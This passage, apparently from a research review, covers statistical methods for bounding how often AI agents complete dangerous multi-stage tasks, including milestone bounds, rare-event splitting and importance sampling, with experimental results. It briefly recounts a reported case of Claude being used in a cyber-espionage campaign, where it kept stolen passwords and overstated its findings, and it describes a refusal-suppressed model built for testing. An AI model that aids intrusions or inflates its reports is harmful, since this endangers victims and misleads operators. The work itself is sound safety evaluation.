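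For a system that fails only when every component fails, their upper bound is ln(1/α)/N, where N is the total number of failure-free tests over all components. Forty tests give 3.69/40, or 9.2% (the exact figure is 8.8%), which is no better than the bound from forty failed full runs. The bound doesn't depend on how the evaluator divides the tests, so forty failed runs at one stage and none at the other three would give the same result.

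The result also covers tasks with several routes, provided the evaluator knows them all. N is then the number of failed runs on the stages of the least-tested route. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) shows how to find the best division of tests. In one of its examples, translated to agents, a task has five stages, A to E. The agent can complete it by passing A and B, or B and C, or A, C and D, or E alone. The best plan gives 20% of the runs to each of A, B and C, 40% to E and none to D. With forty failed runs, every route then has sixteen failures, and the bound is 23%.

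The table compares the methods on the same forty failures, for the actual four stages and for the imagined split into eight.

| Method | Four stages, ten failures each | Eight stages, five failures each |
|---|---|---|
| Product of per-stage bounds | 1 in 110 | 1 in 180 |
| Product with Bonferroni correction | 1 in 40 | 1 in 21 |
| Beta posteriors, uniform priors | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Joint bound | 1 in 16,600 | 1 in 276 million |
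| Any dependence between stages | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |

The bottom row depends only on the number of failures, so it shows what the data contribute without the other assumptions about stages. Forty failures lower the bound from 100% to 8.8%, a factor of about 11. Assuming that the stage rates multiply lowers it to 1 in 16,600, a further factor of about 1,500. The joint bound is the product of four factors of 8.8%, and the data justify only one of them, which would still be the case with eight stages.

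More testing doesn't close the gap between the two bounds. Doubling the runs to twenty per stage halves the bound that allows any dependence, to 4.5%, but lowers the joint bound about fifteenfold, to 1 in 240,000. Five failures at each of four independent stages, twenty runs in all, are enough to claim a success rate below 1 in 1,000 at the 97.5% level. Without assuming independence, the same claim takes about 3,700 failures. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at the 99% level.

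## How many further attempts a record of failures covers

The last section's bounds on "Implement paper" apply to a single attempt at the whole task, not to a campaign of many attempts.

Software engineers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the tester can only test the whole system. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a calculation by Littlewood and Wright (1997) of how many tests a program needs before an assessor can claim that it will handle the next m demands correctly. They start from a uniform prior on the program's failure rate. The same calculation works for an agent if a failed run takes the place of a correctly handled demand. After n failed full runs and no successes, the probability that the next m runs also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). An evaluator therefore needs 98 failed runs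 to claim with 99% probability that the next run will fail, and 9,899 to claim with the same probability that the next 100 will all fail.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many future attempts failures at separate stages can cover. The number depends mostly on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

### What a failure erases

In their model, a task has k milestones that the agent must pass in order, and a campaign has a budget of B attempts. An attempt is one try at the next milestone, not a run of the whole task. After a success, the agent moves on to the next milestone. After a failure, the two extremes are full reset, where the agent goes back to the start of the task, and full retention, where it keeps every milestone it has passed and retries the one it failed. For example, an agent that has installed a Bitcoin wallet program but fails to create a wallet still has the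 program on its disk, unless someone wipes the machine after each failure.

Suppose that every stage has the same small success rate p. Under full reset, the agent has to pass all k milestones in a row. This unbroken run of successes can begin at about B different points in the campaign, and each time it has probability pᵏ, so

risk ≈ B × pᵏ

Under full retention, the agent needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. If B is much larger than k, there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so

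risk ≈ (B × p)ᵏ / k!

The first formula is accurate when B × pᵏ is small, and the second when B × p is small. If checkpoints save progress at only some milestones, the risk is between the two results. The table shows the risk for four milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Progress that survives a failure | Formula | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bp⁴ | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
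| The first two milestones, once passed | B²p⁴/2 | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Every milestone passed | B⁴p⁴/24 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk that the agent finishes the task if it starts over each time (full reset), but multiplies that risk by 16 if it keeps all its progress between attempts (full retention). Under full reset, the agent has to pass all four milestones in one attempt, and an extra attempt adds only one more chance to do that. Under full retention, it can pass them in different attempts, so doubling the attempts doubles its chance at each milestone, and these four gains multiply. On average, the agent in the table needs 4,000 attempts to finish under full retention and about a trillion under full reset.

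### Counting where the final run can end

Real stages have different success rates, which the evaluator doesn't know, so a safety claim needs an upper bound that holds for any rates. Under full reset, the unbroken run of k successes that completes the task must end at attempt k, or k + 1, and so on up to B. That leaves B − k + 1 possible end positions. For each position, the probability that the whole run succeeds is at most the product of the stage rates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

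risk ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Under full retention, the multiplier is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *B*. With checkpoints, each segment between them needs its own unbroken run, and the multiplier is the number of possible combinations of the runs' end positions. For *a* segments, this is the number of ways to choose *a* items from *B* − *k* + *a*.

The evaluator uses the failed tests to put an upper limit on the product of the stage rates, then multiplies that limit by the number of positions. The resulting bound doesn't require the attempts to be independent.

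### The four-stage record

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the "Implement paper" record of ten failures at each of four stages. They asked how many attempts the evaluator can allow while keeping the risk that a campaign completes the task below 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

The joint bound limits the product of the four rates to at most 1 in 16,600. Under full reset, B − 3 can then be at most 166, so the record covers 169 attempts. This analytic bound is slightly loose, because it counts some positions that the final run can't occupy. For example, an agent that passes one milestone and then fails has used two attempts, and the final run can't start on the second.

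A computer-assisted proof allows for this by dividing all the combinations of rates that the record leaves plausible into about 1.3 million small regions and bounding the risk in each one. The proof covers 185 attempts, which is the most this method can give, because at 186 an agent with a success rate of 8.81% at every stage has a risk slightly above 1%.

If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts. The agent needs at least four of those to finish, which leaves room for six failures. An agent that kept its progress and had an 8.81% success rate at each stage would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

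If an evaluator counts runs from the start to the first failure, instead of tries at single milestones, the limit is 166 runs. Under full reset, this is close to the limit in attempts because most runs would fail at the first milestone.

The next table changes one feature of the test at a time. The full-reset figures use the analytic bound.

| Test record and accepted risk | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
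|---|---|---|
| Four stages, ten failures each, 1% risk | 169 | 10 |
| Five failures per stage | 15 | 6 |
| Twenty failures per stage | 2,427 | 19 |
| Forty failures per stage | 37,061 | 37 |
| Six stages, ten failures each | 222,455 | 31 |
| Accepted risk of 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

Under full retention, doubling the tests roughly doubles the number of attempts covered, much as in Littlewood and Wright's calculation. Under full reset, doubling the tests multiplies the number of attempts covered by about 15. To cover a million attempts at a risk of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator of a four-stage task needs about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

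Adding two stages raises the full-reset figure more than a thousandfold, so splitting stages can inflate it. Splitting can also lower the single-attempt bounds.

### Where to put the tests

An evaluator with a fixed number of tests should usually spread them equally over the stages. After nᵢ failures at each stage i, small success rates pᵢ remain plausible as long as n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + nₖpₖ is at most about 3.7, the natural logarithm of 40. The upper bound on the product of the rates is its largest value within that limit, which occurs when all the terms nᵢpᵢ are equal. This bound is proportional to 1/(n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ), so for a fixed total number of tests it is lowest when the counts are equal. Splitting forty tests over four stages as 25, 5, 5 and 5 gives a bound about three times as high as running 10 at each stage.

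Some stages may need no tests, because the agent would almost certainly get through them within its budget of attempts. Suppose that a task has four milestones with success rates of 1 in 1,000 each, that the agent keeps its progress once it has passed the third, and that it has 100,000 attempts. The fourth milestone takes 1,000 attempts on average, so it barely lowers the agent's chance of finishing the task. The first three have to succeed in a row, which takes about a billion attempts on average, so the risk that the agent finishes the task is about 1 in 10,000 and depends almost entirely on those three milestones.

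Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for rare risks and large budgets, the plan that needs the fewest tests must divide them equally among the stages that remain hard and give the others a negligible share. This count assumes that the agent fails every test. A stage that the agent has a moderate chance of passing within the budget needs some tests, but fewer than a hard one. The evaluator must choose the reset rule and the budget before testing, since they determine which stages are hard.

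### The assumption that the tests can't check

All of these bounds assume that, whatever has already happened in the campaign, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone in deployment is no higher than the rate measured for that stage from prepared states. The agent may remember earlier attempts, change its approach or take advice from a user, as long as none of this raises its chance above the measured rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their tests do not check it.

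Learning between attempts can make a record of failures a poor guide to later attempts. *DAEDALUS* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that stores a lesson only after it has turned a failure into repeated success. In *Darwinian Memory* (2026), two open models that operated graphical interfaces improved by 24.0% and 29.4% over five rounds with a memory of earlier work, and stagnated without one. But in *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of language models that plan actions for robots, giving models records of up to three earlier executions had an inconclusive overall effect on success, and the effect varied between models and tasks.

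Even modest learning would reduce the number of attempts a record covers. If the agent's rates in deployment could be twice the measured ones at all four stages, their product would be 16 times higher, and the "Implement paper" record would cover 13 attempts under full reset instead of 169.

A hidden cause that affects every attempt in a campaign also breaks the assumption, because the first success then makes later ones much more likely, even if the average rate at each stage matches the tests.

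Unlisted routes are a problem here too. If an agent can finish by an unlisted route in 1 run out of 1,000, that route alone gives it a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 166 complete runs, compared with the 1% that the evaluator claimed.

### Do real agents keep their progress?

An agent working on a computer usually leaves something behind. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude kept its working context across sessions over several days. It also wrote files listing the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of the attack, so that the operators could resume after an interruption. The group apparently passed its access to some networks to other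 teams. The campaign was much closer to full retention than to full reset.

Ordinary software work is similar. In one Anthropic setup, one agent turned a product specification into a list of tasks, and a second agent implemented them one at a time and left files for the next session.

Agents also keep progress within a single run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models used a tool that let them keep track of more of their history, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A long run can include many tries at the same obstacle, so what the evaluator counts as one attempt may be a series of tries in which the agent keeps its progress. A deployed agent with a higher token limit than the tested one may also exceed the measured success rates without learning anything between attempts.

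Saved progress is less useful when the agent can't tell whether it is real. Claude often overstated its findings during the espionage campaign and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found that extra computation helps most where agents can verify their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or delayed. This suggests that retention describes hacking and programming better than it describes planning something like a laboratory experiment whose result arrives weeks later.

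Some failures erase progress. A company that notices an intruder can close the point of entry and change the stolen passwords, and a failed experiment can use up the only sample. Even then, the attacker or experimenter keeps what they learned. For tasks on a computer, full retention is the safer default assumption, and a developer who relies on the full-reset figure should be able to say what erases the agent's progress. Neither number of attempts is large for a determined attacker. Even at $10 each, about the average for one of AISI's full runs, 169 attempts would cost less than $1,700.

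*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new type of aircraft may make only about a thousand test flights but 100 million or more flights in service. It argues that certification needs to cover only the first six months and the few aircraft then in use, and that the failure-free flights from that period then support a claim about the next six months and a larger fleet. A developer could similarly release an agent to a few users with a limited number of attempts, and raise the limit as failures accumulate. But the developer would have to see those attempts and recognise which ones failed, which is impossible once users can run the model on their own computers.

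## Rare-event simulation in physics and engineering

Milestone evaluations resemble methods that physicists and engineers have used since about 1950 to estimate very small probabilities by simulation. These methods make a rare event happen more often, then correct the estimate to account for this. In splitting, researchers restart simulated runs from intermediate points that earlier runs reached. In importance sampling, they sample from a distribution altered to make the event common, then reweight the results. Mathematicians have proved when these methods give the right answer on average, but the proofs don't apply to every kind of milestone evaluation.

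### Splitting

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, for particles passing through a radiation shield. The shield stops almost every particle, so a direct simulation rarely produces one that gets through. Splitting replaces each particle that gets part of the way with several copies and simulates each copy separately. The RESTART method of 1991 brought the idea to telecommunications, where the rare event is typically a queue that fills up and loses data.

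Splitting needs a progress measure, a number that the researcher can calculate at any moment of a run and that rises as the run nears the event. For the shield, this is how deep the particle has got. A common version has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses several levels of the progress measure, the last of which is the rare event itself.
2. A fixed number of runs start from the beginning. Each continues until it reaches the first level or fails.
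3. The researcher records the fraction that reached the level and saves the full state of each of those runs.
4. The same number of new runs start from the saved states, with a state picked at random for each run, and continue with fresh randomness towards the next level.
5. After repeating this up to the last level, the researcher multiplies the fractions.

The saved state has to be complete. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which uses splitting to study network failures, stores everything needed to restart the simulator. For an AI agent, that would include the files on its machine, its running programs and the text in the model's memory.

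Other versions turn each run that reaches a level into a set number of copies. Glasserman and colleagues showed in 1999 how much this number matters. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, each run that gets there should become about ten copies. With five copies, the number of runs halves at each level and soon reaches zero, while with twenty it doubles at each level and soon requires too much computation.

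### Why the estimate is right on average

Splitting is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true probability over many repetitions. Each saved state has some probability h that a run continuing from it will eventually reach the goal. At the start of the task, h equals p, the probability the researcher wants to estimate.

A run that continues from a saved state to the next level either fails, which makes h zero, or arrives in a new state with its own h. On average the new value equals the old one, because the chance of eventual success is the average of the chances after one more stage. So if the researcher multiplied the fractions measured so far by the average h of the saved states, the result would equal p on average at every level. At the goal h is 1, so the product of the fractions alone equals p on average.

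As with any product of stage rates, the stages don't have to be independent, but every successful run must pass through every level. Restarted runs must also behave as the original ones would have.

*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that existing implementations are generally biased for processes in continuous time, because a computer can only approximate the moment when such a process crosses a level. Agents act in separate steps, so they don't have this problem.

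### One in a million with six levels

Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in a million, and the researcher can place six levels so that one run in ten gets from each to the next. With 1,000 runs per level, each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The six variances add up to about 0.054, for a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct simulation would need roughly 18 million full runs for the same precision, compared with 6,000 single-stage runs.

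Most full runs fail at the first stage, so 6,000 stage runs take about as much work as 5,400 full runs. Those full runs would have about a 0.5% chance of producing even one success.

The 23% relative error applies when all saved states at a level are equally good. If half of them lead to the next level 20% of the time and the other half never do, the relative error rises to about a third. Direct simulation would need more than 9 million full runs to match that.

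The exact position of the levels has a fairly small effect on the error. With the same 6,000 stage runs, twelve levels with a 32% success rate at each also give an error of about 23%, while three levels with a 1 in 100 success rate at each give about 39%.

A researcher often can't tell in advance where to put the levels. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Cérou and Guyader introduced in 2007, chooses them during the simulation. The researcher might start 1,000 runs, rank them by how far each got, set the first level at the point the best 100 reached, and replace the other 900 with copies of those 100. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that certain algorithms of this kind still give estimates that are correct on average. These algorithms work best with a progress measure that has many possible values, whereas a list of four milestones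 can sort runs into only a few groups.

### Subset simulation and weighted ensembles

Some problems have no process that unfolds over time, so there is nothing to restart. For example, an engineer may want to know the probability that a building will bend beyond a safe limit, given uncertain loads and material strengths. Each trial is a single draw of all these quantities.

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, estimates the probability of a rare failure using a series of levels, such as 10, 20 and 30 centimetres of bending. It multiplies the fraction of draws that pass the first level by the fraction of draws beyond each level that also pass the next. To get more draws beyond a level, it uses a Markov chain, in which each draw is a small random change to the one before. The chain rejects any change that falls back below the level, and accepts or rejects the others by a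 rule that keeps the draws in proportion to their original probabilities. Neighbouring draws are similar, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. A chain that starts near one kind of failure may also never find another kind.

Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method to subset simulation. But agent runs do unfold over time, so splitting is the closer match.

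They also suggest weighted-ensemble sampling as a way to improve on milestones. Huber and Kim developed it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Each run carries a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researcher divides the range of progress into bins and, at regular intervals, evens out the number of runs in each:

- In a bin with too few runs, one run becomes two copies, each with half its weight.
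- In a bin with too many, two runs merge. One of them survives, with a probability proportional to its weight, and takes on the weight of both.

The total weight that arrives at the goal estimates the probability of success. Copying and merging don't change the expected weight of any state, so the estimate is right on average for any choice of bins, and a bad choice only adds random error. Runs can skip bins or return to earlier ones, whereas a milestone estimate leaves out any run that takes the steps in a different order. This makes the method attractive for agents, which often undo their own work or find shortcuts.

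### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the researcher replaces the original distribution p with an altered distribution q that produces the event more often. Each sampled outcome x then counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Importance sampling draws samples from an altered distribution q, chosen to make success more likely than under the original distribution p. It weights each success by its probability under p divided by its probability under q, so a success that q makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a success. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples. It is correct on average if q can produce every successful outcome that p can.

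However, a few very large weights can put the estimate far off in almost every test, even though it is correct on average. Suppose a model produces a harmful output in two ways, A with a probability of 1 in 10 million and B with a probability of 9 in 10 million, for a total of 1 in a million. The altered model produces A half the time, but B only once in 100,000 samples. In a test with 1,000 samples, about 500 are A, each with a weight of 0.0000002. In 99 tests out of 100, B never appears and the estimate is 1 in 10 million, ten times too low. In the remaining test, a single B with a weight of 0.09 raises the estimate to about 90 times the true value.

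Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the error into two parts. If the altered model produces the event in a fraction r of N samples, the relative variance is

[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / N

where D measures how unevenly the altered model raises the probabilities of the different successful outcomes. In the example, the first term is 1 and the second is about 81,000. The best possible q would raise all of these probabilities by the same factor, so that D = 0 and r = 1, but constructing it requires knowing the answer already.

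A researcher can easily miss the problem, because in the 99 tests without B all the successes have the same weight and the estimate looks very stable. Yang and colleagues use the spread of the observed weights to guide their method, but warn that the spread can look acceptable even when routes missing from the sample make the true error arbitrarily large.

Long outputs make the weights harder to control, because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token's ratio is randomly either 1.05 or 0.95, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 5 in either direction after 1,000 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, which an agent can easily write in a long run, the factor is about 7 million.

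Expert best-of-N also resembles importance sampling, with the expert's choices serving as the altered distribution. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that its weights are not the ratios p(x)/q(x) used in importance sampling.

### What milestone evaluations keep and what they drop

Starting each stage from the agent's own successful runs of the previous stage is splitting, with milestones as levels. The proof above then applies, provided every successful run passes every milestone in order. An evaluator who starts from human-built states can still restart at each stage and multiply the stage success rates, but the proof no longer applies, because the agent's chance of finishing from those states may differ from its chance from states it reaches itself.

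Prepared states let the evaluator test later stages even if the agent never passes an earlier one, whereas splitting stops as soon as no run reaches the next level. If each of six stages has a 10% success rate and gets only ten runs, splitting gives an estimate of zero in about 92% of tests. In the other 8%, the estimate is on average 13 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

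The choice of progress measure also matters. Suppose an agent has to take over every machine in a company network, and the evaluator measures progress by the number of machines it controls. One run in ten takes over three ordinary machines that lead nowhere. One run in 1,000 finds an administrator's password, which soon opens the whole network. If the evaluator starts 1,000 runs and sets the first level at three machines, about 100 runs reach it, nearly all of them in dead ends. In 37% of such tests, no run finds the password, so every saved state is a dead end. Extra copies of the dead ends don't help, so most of the effort is wasted.

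The estimate would still be right on average in this case, because a run with the password also controls three machines before it controls all of them. But if the goal were to steal one file, and the password opened that file from the first machine, these runs would succeed without reaching the three-machine level. The estimate would then be too low, as it is whenever a list of milestones leaves out a route to success.

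The ideal progress measure is the chance of eventual success from the current state, but Yang and colleagues point out that calculating it includes solving the original problem, since its value at the start is the probability being estimated. To guide a search in practice, they recommend using a condition that every route to the event must meet. For example, if the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and deleting important data, a signal that rewards any delete command covers every route. It also rewards many harmless attempts that lack permission, which requires extra samples, but a signal that misses some routes can make the estimate wrong. Similarly, a loose milestone that every successful run passes is safer than a specific one that some successful runs skip.

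### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have used these methods on language models since 2024, mostly for single responses. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, studied a deliberately simple case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input makes a small model output one particular token next. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each combination of model and input type. They then tested four estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, allowing each method only 65,536 model calls.

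Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target token more likely. The model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, guided the search. The other two methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output) and extrapolated into its tail. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

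Wu and Hilton nevertheless gave an argument for extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find examples of the rare event, which is sometimes impossible. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the hash as random would still make it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

Before ranking the methods, they also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, because many estimates were exactly zero and their scoring rule couldn't handle zeros. An evaluator who doesn't know the true probabilities can't make this adjustment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models and inputs without it. The importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the better extrapolation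 method overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu then applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the activations. They measured progress as the model's score for the target token minus its score for the best alternative. The estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from extrapolation, but their errors varied more from token to token. Splitting was better or roughly tied when the scoring penalized errors in both directions about equally, but extrapolation was better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who wants to show that an agent is safe would have reason to prefer scoring that penalizes underestimates more.

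The splitting method also shared a weakness with prepared states, because it drew activations from a fitted distribution instead of the ones the model produces. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this mismatch.

### Sampling whole responses

In the studies above, the randomness comes from the input. Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a rare response. This is closer to an agent attempting the same task many times.

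*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses an unsafe version of the model for importance sampling. This version is made by finding a direction in the original model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse, and adding that direction while the model writes. The unsafe version can write only the first part of a response and leave the rest to the original model, which limits the weights because only the first part contributes to them. On five models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per question, so it provides little evidence about probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

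In the same study, rewording a harmful request without any attempt to trick the model often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from molecular simulation. The researchers cut a finished text at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured unusual texts. They repeated this many times, varied the strength of the bias from mild to strong, and combined the samples to cover the range from ordinary to very rare texts. They used the method to study how often a tiny model that writes children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read.

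Yang and colleagues studied even rarer events, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They changed the model's weights until it often produced the target event, while limiting how far it could drift from the original. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a response of up to 50 tokens. For these, they could calculate the true probability precisely from the model's next-token probabilities.

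Yang and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 Small, using events with probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. With 128 samples, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth, whereas 128 plain samples would almost certainly contain no examples. Training the altered model took 38,400 samples per event. Even counting those samples, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events around 1 in 10 million or rarer. In the same study, the method of Dorman and colleagues found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with somewhat more computing time.

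The gains were much smaller for events with several parts, which are more like agent tasks. When three words had to appear in a set order, the advantage was 35-fold at a probability of about 1 in 800,000. When the words could appear in any order, the largest advantage was 11-fold, at about 1 in 270,000. When any order is allowed, the altered model has to cover all of them, which makes the weights harder to control. In both cases, plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 10,000. GPT-2 Small is a very small model by current standards, and 50 tokens is far less than an agent writes in one run.

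### Forecasting from many queries

Queries differ greatly in their chance of producing a harmful response, and the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues uses this variation. The researchers measure the chance for each query in a small test set, then forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set. They don't alter the model or restart anything.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The steps are as follows:

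1. For each query, calculate its probability P of producing the harmful response, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln P), which rises with P.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries at or above each score. The theory predicts a roughly straight line for many distributions.
3. Fit the line and extend it to the fraction of interest, such as 1 in 100,000.

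Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts from larger test sets were better, and with 900 queries, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time.

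These figures are for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. The real concern is any response with useful instructions, and measuring that probability requires sampling each query many times. In a smaller test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 500 samples per query, the method correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

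An evaluator could try the same approach on agents by testing many versions of a task and forecasting the success rate on the easiest one. But this requires at least ten versions with measurable success rates, so the evaluator can't fit a line if the agent fails every run of every version. The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, while a malicious user would look for queries more likely to succeed.

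### Splitting on agents

Two studies from 2026 bring splitting closer to agents. Both use sequential Monte Carlo methods, which copy promising samples and drop the others. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) treats splitting as the version of these methods that uses a hard cut-off at each level instead of gradually changing weights.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to prompts. It moves through prompts that lead to increasingly severe responses and tracks how rare each severity level is, without access to the model's internals. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a chatbot breaks its safety rules per turn when a given share of its users are malicious. It notes that no natural progress measure exists for this, so it learns one from the internal activations of a safety classifier. Both methods estimate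 the chance of a harmful response and do not restart an agent partway through a long task.

An evaluator could in principle do that by saving a copy of the agent's virtual machine and its full conversation at each milestone, then starting as many new runs from there as they like. The earlier benchmark of long command-line tasks reported a cost of $10.8 per run. At that rate, a sixth of a run costs about $1.80, and the six-level example would cost around $11,000. Getting the same precision from full runs would cost about $36 million.

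Saving the state is harder when a task involves outside services. An evaluator can copy a simulated company network, but not a real website where the agent has opened an account or a person it has exchanged emails with. Copies of the run that share an account would also interfere with each other.

The main obstacle is still that splitting needs some runs to make partial progress. If no run passes the first milestone, the evaluator can add an easier level before it, but only if they can recognise partial progress towards it. At a crux step, there may be no measurable progress before the agent has the insight it needs.

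## Experiments that compare milestone estimates with measured success rates

Evaluators can check a milestone estimate only on a task that the agent sometimes completes, because they need a measured success rate to compare it with. Højmark and colleagues did this for ten short tasks in 2024. Later studies have compared success on separate subtasks with success on the whole task, in areas from chained maths problems to managing an investment portfolio.

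### Ten short tasks

The tasks had two to eight stages and involved running commands, writing Python code and solving logic or maths problems. Several came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Højmark and colleagues picked tasks in which each stage depends on the result of the previous one, which should suit the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four, and both models are now long out of date.

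The experiment had four steps for each task:

1. The researchers ran 100 full attempts of up to 30 messages each. The prompt told the agent to submit certain intermediate results along the way.
2. They ran the first stage 100 times with the same prompt, and saved the text of each successful run and the number of messages it had left.
3. They ran each later stage 100 times from resampled starts.
4. They multiplied the stage success rates and calculated a 97.5% upper bound with Phuong and colleagues' uniform-prior method.

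They then graded the full attempts by two rules. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order, as well as the correct final answer. Under the lenient rule, only the final answer had to be correct.

| Task | Stages | Milestone estimate | Upper bound | Measured, strict rule | Measured, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
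| Freon volume | 2 | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 2 | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

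Under the strict rule, nine of the ten measured rates fell within the 97.5% bounds. The exception was the agent script task, probably because the few runs that passed its first stage left poor starting points. Under the lenient rule, seven of the ten measured rates were above the upper bound. (Expert best-of-N underestimated the rates on these tasks even more severely.)

Averaged over the ten tasks, the milestone estimate was 44%, the strict rate 46% and the lenient rate 58%. The method therefore estimated quite accurately how often an agent passes every listed milestone in order. Nearly all of the gap between the estimate and the lenient rate came from runs that reached the right answer another way.

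The two rules graded the same 100 runs, so the difference between their success counts is the number of such runs: 33 each for the scavenger hunt and freon volume, 22 for food sales and 10 for Secret Santa. Højmark and colleagues didn't sort these runs by cause, but the tasks suggest some explanations. In freon volume and food sales, the agent calculates quantities in two steps and can do both together without submitting the first result. In the scavenger hunt, each text file contains a puzzle that leads to the next file, and an agent that can list the folders may be able to skip ahead. Agents also sometimes guessed the output of a long program without running it.

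The number of stages mattered less than whether an agent could skip them. In "double then double", the task with the most stages, the agent submits 1, then 2, then 4 and so on. Every run with the right final answer had also submitted all the earlier values.

### Why these tasks can't test very small rates

The measured rates also have sampling error. For a task with a true rate of 50%, the standard error over 100 runs is 5 percentage points. Even if the milestone method were unbiased, this error would push the measured rate above the upper bound roughly one time in ten. The measured rate exceeded the upper bound by less than two points for the Collatz and marathon tasks, which could easily be chance. The excess for the scavenger hunt, freon volume and food sales tasks was much too large to be chance.

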